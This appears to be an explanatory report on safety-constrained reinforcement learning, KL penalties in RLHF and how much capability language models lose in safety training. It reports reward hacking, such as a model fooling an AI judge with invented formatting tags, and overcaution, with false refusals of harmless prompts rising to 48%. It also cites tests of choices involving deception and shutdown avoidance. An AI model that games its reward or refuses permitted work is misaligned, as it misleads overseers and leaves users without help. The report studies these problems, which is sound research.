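| Task | Curriculum compared with direct training | Transfer compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | Better | No benefit |
| Reacher Reach: touch a target with a robot arm while avoiding hazards | Better for all methods except one | All methods except one broke the limit |
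| Point Goal: reach targets while avoiding hazards | No better | No better |

Starting from an unconstrained policy hurt on Reacher Reach, although it had helped on Walker Pathway. The Reacher robots had learned to earn rewards in unsafe ways, and most of the methods could not correct this in the remaining steps. So a capable policy can be a poor starting point if its skills depend on breaking the safety limit.

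These results come from a fixed amount of training, and some of the cautious robots might have improved with more. Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far each update could change the policy on an easy block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its safety cost stayed at about 25.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learners that must never break the limit. Unconstrained training on the hardest Walker Pathway task ended with an average cost of 36.7, so transfer started from a policy that was clearly unsafe. Even with the constraint, three of the four standard methods exceeded the cost limit while training on an easy version of another task, in which a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit. All three met the cost limit by the end.

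### Tightening the constraint gradually

A developer can also apply a constraint weakly at first and strengthen it in steps. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that start with random noise and refine it into an action. The policies could already do their tasks. The extra training was meant to make them safer, for instance by stopping them from poking objects with the gripper, and it gave no reward for completing the task.

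The method penalises unsafe actions while keeping the policy close to its previous behaviour. In theory, the final policy is the same whether the full penalty is applied at once or in stages. Suppose the delivery robot drives fast 90% of the time. Applying the full penalty at once multiplies the weight on driving fast by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, which reduces the share of fast driving to about 14%. Four rounds that each multiply the weight by e⁻¹ reduce the share to 77%, 55%, 31% and finally the same 14%.

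This equivalence assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. In practice, the robot learns only from its own attempts. A sudden large change can make it act strangely and end up in situations it has never seen, where its next attempts are even worse. With no reward for completing the task, nothing in the training corrects this. Wu and colleagues call this irreversible out-of-distribution collapse.

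They compared the two schedules directly. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the policy forgot much of how to do its tasks and performance dropped sharply. When they increased the penalty by an equal amount each round, performance improved steadily. Making the penalty too large caused a similar collapse, so gradual tightening still requires a sensible final penalty.

On seven simulated two-armed tasks, such as pouring water and stacking blocks, the gradual method raised the average success rate of one standard policy from 45% to 73%. The share of attempts with no safety violation rose from 41% to 65%. Three other policies also improved on both measures, including one whose success rate went from 56% to 81%. Safety and success probably rose together because following these constraints is also good technique. A robot that lines up a bottle with the cup is less likely to spill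 and more likely to finish the task. A constraint that forbids a useful action might not raise the success rate.

The collapse is irreversible only if training continues from the damaged policy. A developer who has saved the original policy can go back to it and tighten the constraint more slowly, in which case the collapse only delays progress.

### When the path decides the endpoint

The endpoint depends on the path when the safe regions are separate and the learner has a poor starting point in a region that does not contain the best option. Separate regions do not change the endpoint on their own, because SafeOpt can explore them all and choose the best option if it starts with a safe example in each. A poor starting point does not have to matter either. In the turbine example, SafeOpt went from a score of 322 to 101 without leaving the first region.

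A poor start can also matter within a single region. CPO, for example, could get stuck below the best safe reward, and how far below depended on its first policy. Irreversible steps make either problem permanent because the learner cannot go back.

If a developer accepts only small changes that it can already show are safe, successive improvements may stay in the same region for many cycles. Evidence about untried options can move them elsewhere, and it can come from a simulator, a test with a reliable backup, or experience with a related system. For example, Berkenkamp and colleagues used what they learned from flying a quadrotor at one speed to choose safe settings for another.

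It is harder to say whether large AI models have separate safe regions. A robot's speed is a number, and it is reasonable to assume that 8 km/h is about as safe as 8.1. Nobody has an equally obvious way to measure the distance between two sets of training data, or a value of L that limits how much a model's safety can change between them. Without these, a developer cannot calculate the reachable safe set, and may not be able to tell whether a series of improvement cycles has found the best safe option or is cut off from a better one by unsafe options.

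## What happens when each round must stay close to an earlier model?

Many developers penalise a language model during training according to how far its answers have moved from those of an earlier model. Depending on which earlier model they use, the same penalty can determine where training ends or only slow it down.

### Why training penalises distance

No simple formula can score how helpful an answer is, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

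The reward model makes mistakes, especially on answers unlike those it learned from. If people usually preferred the longer answer, it may give a rambling one too high a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on this reward alone may exploit such errors. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model, often one that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers:

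maximise R(π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here R(π) is the new model's expected reward, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers y.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question in three ways. It avoids the question with probability 0.90, answers briefly with probability 0.09, and gives a full explanation with probability 0.01. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Always giving the full explanation would earn 2, but the penalty would be log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The chatbot would score higher by shifting only some of the probability from avoiding the question to the two kinds of answer.

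### Fixed and reset references

The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact form:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r(y), and dividing by Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the quantity to maximise as β log Z − β × KL(π‖π₁). The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is zero only when the new model equals π₁.

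In the example, the three weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e and 0.01 × e², or about 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06.

If the reference stays fixed at the original chatbot, a second round with the same reward has the same optimum, so the chatbot's probabilities stay at 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 in every later round. If the developer makes each new model the reference for the next round, every round multiplies each answer's weight by exp(r(y)/β) again. After T rounds, that weight is π₀(y) × exp(T × r(y)/β).

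| Rounds with resets | Avoids question | Brief answer | Full explanation | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 4.2 |

With a fixed reference, β determines where the chatbot ends up. Halving β to 0.5 would take the chatbot to the probabilities in the two-round row, and more rounds would not move it further. If the reference is reset, β affects only how quickly the chatbot changes, so doubling it to 2 would mean the chatbot needed ten rounds to reach the probabilities it now reaches in five.

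Neither design can reach an answer whose starting probability is exactly zero, because zero times any factor is still zero. Language models usually give every answer some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it can be extremely small for a whole sequence of words. In theory, resets can still make such an answer likely. If its probability starts at 10⁻³⁰ and its reward is 1 higher than the usual answer's, it becomes more likely than the usual answer after 70 rounds. In practice, a model learns from the answers it produces, and it would almost certainly never produce this one.

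In real training, a model can even lose correct answers that it could find at the start. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models could solve before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. With a limited number of attempts per question, more questions went from at least one correct answer to none than the other way round.

### Resets in long training runs

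DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with rewards for correct answers in the required format. Every 400 steps, the company replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. We can't tell from the rise alone how much these replacements contributed.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) method reset the reference model only when training ran into trouble. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight consecutive runs, using about 16,000 GPU hours. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, scores improved again. The finished model gained 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8%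 on logic puzzles over the starting model. Part of the logic gain came from learning to put answers in the right format.

The team used resets because the penalty can come to dominate training as the model moves away from a fixed reference, leaving little room for useful changes. That reason is plausible, but each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates, and later runs added new data, changed the rewards or allowed longer answers.

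The penalty was also tiny (β = 0.0001). Taken literally, the formula would multiply the odds of an answer that earns a reward of 1 over one that earns 0 by e^10,000, so even a fixed reference model would hardly limit where training could end up. The resets probably helped by restarting stalled training rather than by raising the limit on what it could reach.

ProRL still levelled off. According to *BroRL* (2025), training beyond 3,000 steps raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, before it slipped to 62.02. Increasing the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512 raised the score to 62.85 in 134 steps. At least some of the plateau therefore came from trying too few answers per question.

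Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two designs directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and a smaller one learned from its choices and supplied the reward. The table shows how often the large model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

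| Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

According to the formula, five rounds at β should give the same result as one round at β/5 with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by comparing runs at β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without them. After 1,200 steps, the smaller model's reward was about the same in both runs, as the formula predicts, but the larger model's score was much higher with resets.

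They suggest that long rounds let training settle where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, and where the learned reward tends to be more accurate. The advantage did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions. With resets, the smallest model's win rate was 17.4% rather than 16.9%, but the largest model's was 49.2% rather than 52.8%.

### When the reward is wrong

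Suppose the chatbot's full explanation sounds convincing but is made up. Its true value is 0, but the reward model still scores it 2. With a fixed reference, training raises the average true value of the chatbot's answers from 0.09 to 0.20, where it stays. With resets, the average reaches 0.32 after two rounds, then falls to 0.06 after five, lower than before training. By then the chatbot makes up an explanation 94% of the time.

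*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about good answers and the reward as evidence that updates it. In those terms, a developer who resets the reference model without collecting new feedback counts the same evidence, including its errors, again in every round.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They also used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the large model's score rose and then declined. In their reinforcement learning runs, it roughly followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

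true reward = d × (a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

How far a model can safely move also depends on the amount of feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simplified problem with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence. It proves that the greatest possible true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

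In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward closely followed √log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve.

Under this rule, doubling the useful distance requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Resets let the distance grow every round, so it can soon exceed the useful distance for a reward model trained only once. The proof assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their true rewards, so collecting new comparisons on each round's answers might do better.

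Gao and colleagues worked out that if a developer trains a new reward model on fresh feedback for each of k rounds, and a and b stay the same, the true reward at a given total distance d rises by b × d × log k. Taken at face value, this result means every round could add as much as the first.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found smaller gains. They ran four rounds on a model with 410 million parameters, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model each time. For most methods, progress slowed after the third round. The best results came from combining all the comparisons collected so far and restarting each round from the original model. Even with this fixed reference, later rounds could produce better models because the reward model improved between rounds.

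Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's model, rather than the original, and penalising distance from that model. This version exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover, with its average true reward staying at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original avoided the problem, but it meant that later rounds could not build on earlier training.

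The strength of the penalty may explain why resets helped Ackermann and colleagues but failed for Wolf and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues used β values from 0.2 to 0.4 in the reset runs of their summarising experiments, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. A weak penalty lets one round of training go far past the peak in true reward, and a reset then makes the damaged model the new reference. The two setups also differ in other ways.

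DeepSeek-AI limited exposure to a flawed reward differently, by using preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1. Longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward.

### Training without the penalty

A program that checks a mathematical answer leaves a model less to exploit than a reward model does, so the penalty may not be worth its cost. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without it. Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One reward came from a program that checked the answer and its format. In the other, an AI judge scored correctness. The table gives accuracy after training:

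| Model size and reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, program | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, AI judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, AI judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the checking program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points and the larger model's score hardly at all. With the AI judge, removing the penalty severely hurt the performance of the larger model, which had scored 37.5% before training. In a similar run, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

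Gradient regularisation discourages training from settling where a small change to the model's parameters would greatly change the reward, and it needs no reference model. It did best in all four cases, though Ackermann and colleagues had not tuned the strength of either safeguard for these problems. It could still fail if a reward model gave high scores to a broad range of wrong answers. In these tests, however, at least part of the accuracy lost under the KL penalty was avoidable, because gradient regularisation protected against the same flawed judge and left the model more capable.

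## How much skill do language models lose in safety training?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The training lowered the models' scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension, French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks how a passage continues. People still preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

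A stronger KL penalty greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. It reduced the drop in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although GPT-3 still scored higher on reading comprehension and translation.

InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful, so these losses came mostly from training it to be helpful. Later experiments measured what a model loses when it learns to refuse.

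### Safety training after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, began as the chatbot Qwen-32B-Instruct and learned to reason from worked examples. They then fine-tuned it for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

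The study compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons about the request at length before refusing. The table shows each model's accuracy in mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
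|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more accurate and much more harmful, and safety training then reduced both its accuracy and its harmfulness. After safety training with SafeChain, the model was still more accurate than the original Qwen, but also more harmful. DirectRefusal made it safer than Qwen but left it 8 points less accurate. The AIME scores are rough because the test has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there amounts to three questions.

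Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But in another model they tested, LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced capability without making the model safer. Its GPQA score fell by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on 1,000 harmless examples in the same style, which would show how much of the loss came from the safety content and how much from any narrow fine-tuning.

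### Why accuracy might fall

One possible cause of skill loss is forgetting. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and training only on refusals does not reward the model for staying good at mathematics.

The safety examples may also differ from what the model would write, so that learning to imitate them disrupts its writing in general. SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered the GPQA score of a model already trained on DeepSeek's output by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1 and 8 for LIMO. But it also improved the DeepSeek-trained model's safety less than it improved s1.1's.

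A third possibility is that the model learns to stop reasoning too soon. A model that stopped after one line would do badly on competition mathematics. DirectRefusal did lower accuracy more than SafeChain on all three models, but the two datasets' examples differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show whether shorter reasoning caused the larger drop.

Finally, the model may refuse harmless questions. A benchmark that checks only the final answer counts a refusal as a mistake, even if the model could have solved the problem.

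### Rewriting the safety examples

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar text causes the damage. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original.

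One study applied DGR to three datasets and trained s1.1-7B on each for five epochs. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety dataset | Original text: accuracy | Original text: safe responses | Rewritten text: accuracy | Rewritten text: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
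| STAR-1, which reasons from written policies | 40.7% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT, which first assesses the harm | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Rewriting prevented much of the loss on two of the datasets, but accuracy still fell by 9 to 16 points. In another test, Xie and colleagues varied how many of 600 training examples the model had rewritten. As the share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics questions became more like those it gave before safety training. This supports their explanation, but rewriting DirectRefusal's one-line thought probably also made it longer and more varied, so shortened reasoning could explain part of the difference.

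The best result came from QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the small model responded safely to 98.7% of harmful test requests, and its accuracy on the four benchmarks rose slightly to 59.2%. With the original examples, QLoRA did not improve safety.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the model towards refusal, then has it generate its own safety reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B was safer when trained this way than with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Its reasoning ability was similar, and training took much less time.

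### Keeping updates away from general skills

Another remedy targets forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a few hundred examples of general tasks to estimate which changes to the parameters would affect general skills most. Before each safety update, their method removes the part that lies along those directions. This is called orthogonal gradient projection:

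g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the original safety update, g̃ is the update the method applies, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in directions that matter for general skills. If a model has two parameters and its general skills depend only on the first, the method changes a safety update of (−3, 4) to (0, 4), so the first parameter stays the same.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by ordinary fine-tuning and then with pairs of better and worse answers. They compared projection to the alternative of mixing in 10,000 general examples, which is similar to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT.

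| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | General examples added | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject: resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 34.2 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU: general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Safety training with projection almost completely preserved instruction-following and made the model just as safe as ordinary training did. It did little to preserve science skills, and general knowledge fell slightly further than with ordinary training. Projection prevented only part of the loss on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whose instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary safety training and to 57.7 with projection.

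The method protects only the skills that the general examples represent, which here were helpfulness and truthfulness. Its estimates of which directions to protect also go out of date as the model changes. When training used only pairs of answers, the model's score on the factual test SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without projection. Estimating the directions once, at the start, did not help (1.5%), but updating them every five steps kept the score at 3.4%.

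Projection avoids part of the skill loss, but its repeated estimates lengthened fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Adding the general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

Besides interference between updates, Sun, Zhang and colleagues list poor choices of data, objectives and training settings as possible causes of the alignment tax.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning. It rewards a model for four things when it receives a harmful request: using its reasoning to assess the danger, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful safe advice. Another AI model grades each one against guidelines written for that request. The same training run also rewards correct answers to mathematics, coding and general questions.

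SAVeR² projects the safety update only when it conflicts with reasoning. In the two-parameter example, suppose that increasing the first parameter improves reasoning. SAVeR² would change a safety update of (−3, 4) to (0, 4), but leave (3, 4) unchanged because it also helps reasoning. The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues would change both to (0, 4). SAVeR² also selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so that projection removes less of the safety update.

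Projection works exactly only for infinitely small updates. For real ones, Sun, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the reasoning reward can fall:

loss ≤ (L/2) × Σ η²‖u‖²

The sum runs over all training steps, η is the step size, u is the combined update for safety and reasoning, and L is the maximum rate at which the slope of the reasoning reward can change. Taking twice as many steps of half the size halves the limit on the loss. But every further step adds to the sum, so the proof does not rule out a small loss in each of many improvement cycles. The proof also covers only the reasoning reward used in training, so other skills could fall further.

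In the experiments, average performance barely changed. A 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The average rose slightly for models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Some individual skills suffered. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

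The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its rate of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Projection accounts for only part of this. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. GRPO with a single reward for safe responses lowered the model's general average by less than 4 points, far less than the drop DirectRefusal caused in s1.1, though the two experiments used different models and tests.

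### Lost ability and unwillingness

Safety training can make a model less useful even when it keeps its skills. The original 7-billion-parameter model in the SAVeR² study wrongly refused about 5% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. After SAVeR² training it refused 48%, though its average ability hardly changed. Adding rewards for recognising and answering harmless prompts reduced this to 22%, but also lowered safety on two benchmarks from 99.0% to 96.1%.

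Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with DirectRefusal. s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest before safety training, but only half afterwards. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its safe responses to harmful requests from 38% to 89%, and caused almost as many false refusals as training on the full thousand. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so it probably could already recognise many harmful requests and learned to refuse without learning when refusing was unnecessary.

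The content of the training examples affects how many prompts the model answers. It answered 81% of the XSTest prompts after training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests with helpful answers, but only 44% after training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests.

Some of the accuracy lost in safety training may come from models refusing to answer rather than losing skill. The DirectRefusal models often repeated stock phrases from their training. Xie and colleagues think this explains why the models' answers to MATH-500 questions shared so few words with the original model's. If so, part of the fall in MATH-500 accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2% came from refusing mathematics questions or reciting safety phrases. Sorting the wrong answers into refusals and failed attempts would show how large that part was.

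A developer's next step depends on whether the model has become too cautious or has lost a skill. Training it on harmless requests paired with helpful answers may be enough to make it less cautious, but a lost skill has to be relearned. Either problem could slow the next improvement cycle, since a model that refuses legitimate security or biology tasks is less useful for research in those fields.

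### Putting safety into earlier training

Developers can also start safety training before the model becomes a chatbot. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

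They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The added documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. In situations the documents had not covered, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The difference lasted through ordinary chatbot training, after which models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless chose badly 9% of the time with the documents and 34% without them.

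The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Adding the documents only in the last 10% or 1% of training gave an average of 47% and kept most of the improvement in behaviour. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. The models were also too weak for realistic tests of behaviour.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no loss of skill. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text and gave some of them refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. Models that received this material from the start averaged 37.2% on capability tests. The average was 36.7% for models that first received it 20% of the way through training, 35.6% for those that first received it at 60%, and 36.1% for those that never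 did.

Models that were given the new material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests. But they received more of it too, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The rewritten pages preserved useful facts, which may explain why the model trained on them from the start did best on a trivia test.

### Does the order matter?

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training made the model less safe, and safety training then took away some of its new reasoning ability. So a developer who always trains for safety last may have to repair the same behaviour in every cycle.

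Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tried to make safety last through later capability training. They added a stage between pretraining and chatbot training, in which the model learned from its own written reasoning about harmful requests and general tasks. The reasoning covered what the user wanted, which facts mattered and the possible consequences.

They then fine-tuned the models on general examples alone. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests with the extra stage and 13.6% without it. Its average on general tests was also higher with the extra stage, at 74.9% compared with 59.4%. The stage added about 200 million tokens of training in total, and its general tasks probably account for much of that advantage.

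In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of timing better by using the same written reasoning either in the extra stage or in ordinary fine-tuning. In the extra stage, it reduced harmful answers to 7.5%, with a general average of 74.7%. In ordinary fine-tuning, harmful answers stayed at 22.8% and the average was 68.9%. The two stages can differ in their training settings, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

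The advantage also persisted after reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained models with GRPO, either on a mixture of safety and general prompts or on general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, but by only 1.4 points for the version with the extra stage. General ability hardly changed in either case.

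Some early safety training lasted less well. When Zhao and colleagues used Tice and colleagues' documents in the extra stage for Qwen3-8B, 4.6% of the model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on a balanced mixture, but 18.0% were harmful after fine-tuning on general examples alone. With Zhao and colleagues' own material, the figures were 3.4% and 5.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe how an AI system should act when it could deceive people or gain power, rather than how it should answer harmful requests.

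The table compares the results by when safety enters. The last two rows compare finished models with and without the early safety material.

| When safety enters | Study and model | General skill, percentage points | Safety result | Capability training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning training | Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B with SafeChain | −7.1 | Harmful answers: 60% to 31% | None |
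| After reasoning training, with rewritten text | Xie and colleagues, s1.1-32B | −8.3 | Safe responses: 28% to 94% | None |
| Alongside reasoning training | SAVeR², 7 billion parameters | −0.7 | Safety score: 44 to 93 | None |
| Before chatbot training | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | +15.5 | Harmful answers: 13.6% to 7.6% | General fine-tuning |
| During pretraining | Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | −4 | Bad choices: 34% to 9% | Ordinary chatbot training |

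Models seem to lose less skill when safety training comes early or alongside training in other skills. However, the studies used different models and tests, and SAVeR² and the extra stage both included general tasks, while Huang and colleagues' safety training did not. Mixing in general tasks may therefore matter as much as timing.

The order of training stages can matter even when neither stage concerns safety. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on science and then mathematics made a model worse at both. The opposite order was relatively good for both, and mixing the two subjects avoided most of the harm. Training on one thing at a time may likewise cause some of the skill loss in safety training.

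Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters and applied safety training once. Zhao and colleagues followed their models through later capability training but did not repeat the safety training afterward. To learn whether the loss returns in every cycle, a researcher would have to alternate reasoning and safety training several times and compare the result with a model that received only the reasoning training.

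## Does the cost fall as models and methods improve?

Larger models or better methods might reduce the capability lost to safety constraints in each cycle. In the earlier example of slower growth, the constraints reduced capability by 5% every cycle, and the system reached 2.41 after 20 cycles instead of 6.73. If the loss halved each cycle, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on, the system would reach about 6.08, and the shortfall would never exceed 10%. A loss that shrinks fast enough therefore has a similar effect to a one-off loss.

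### The 10-billion-parameter threshold

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that gave no worked examples. In a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, they explain this by treating aligned behaviour as one more skill, since larger models learn new skills from less data and forget less of what they already know.

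The finding is now mainly of historical interest. The reasoning model s1.1-32B is well above the threshold, and it lost 7 to 31 points of accuracy when Huang and colleagues trained it for safety. Bai and colleagues also trained for helpfulness, which probably explains some of the gains in their larger models.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for a similar threshold in 63 pretrained-only models. In many families, the smaller models got worse at TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, as they got better at HellaSwag. Above a certain size, both scores rose together. That size ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families trained on carefully selected data showed no conflict at any size. Because none of these models had safety training, the results do not measure how much it reduces capability. They do suggest that any threshold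 depends on how a developer trains the model, and that the 10 billion parameter threshold does not apply to all models.

### Safety and skill as directions

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why making a model larger might remove some capability losses from safety constraints but not others. Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. This list, called an internal representation, is a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in the safety direction makes the model safer, and each skill has a direction that improves it fastest.

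The tax rate measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space of skills, which contains every direction that a combination of skill directions can produce:

τ = ‖Pv‖²

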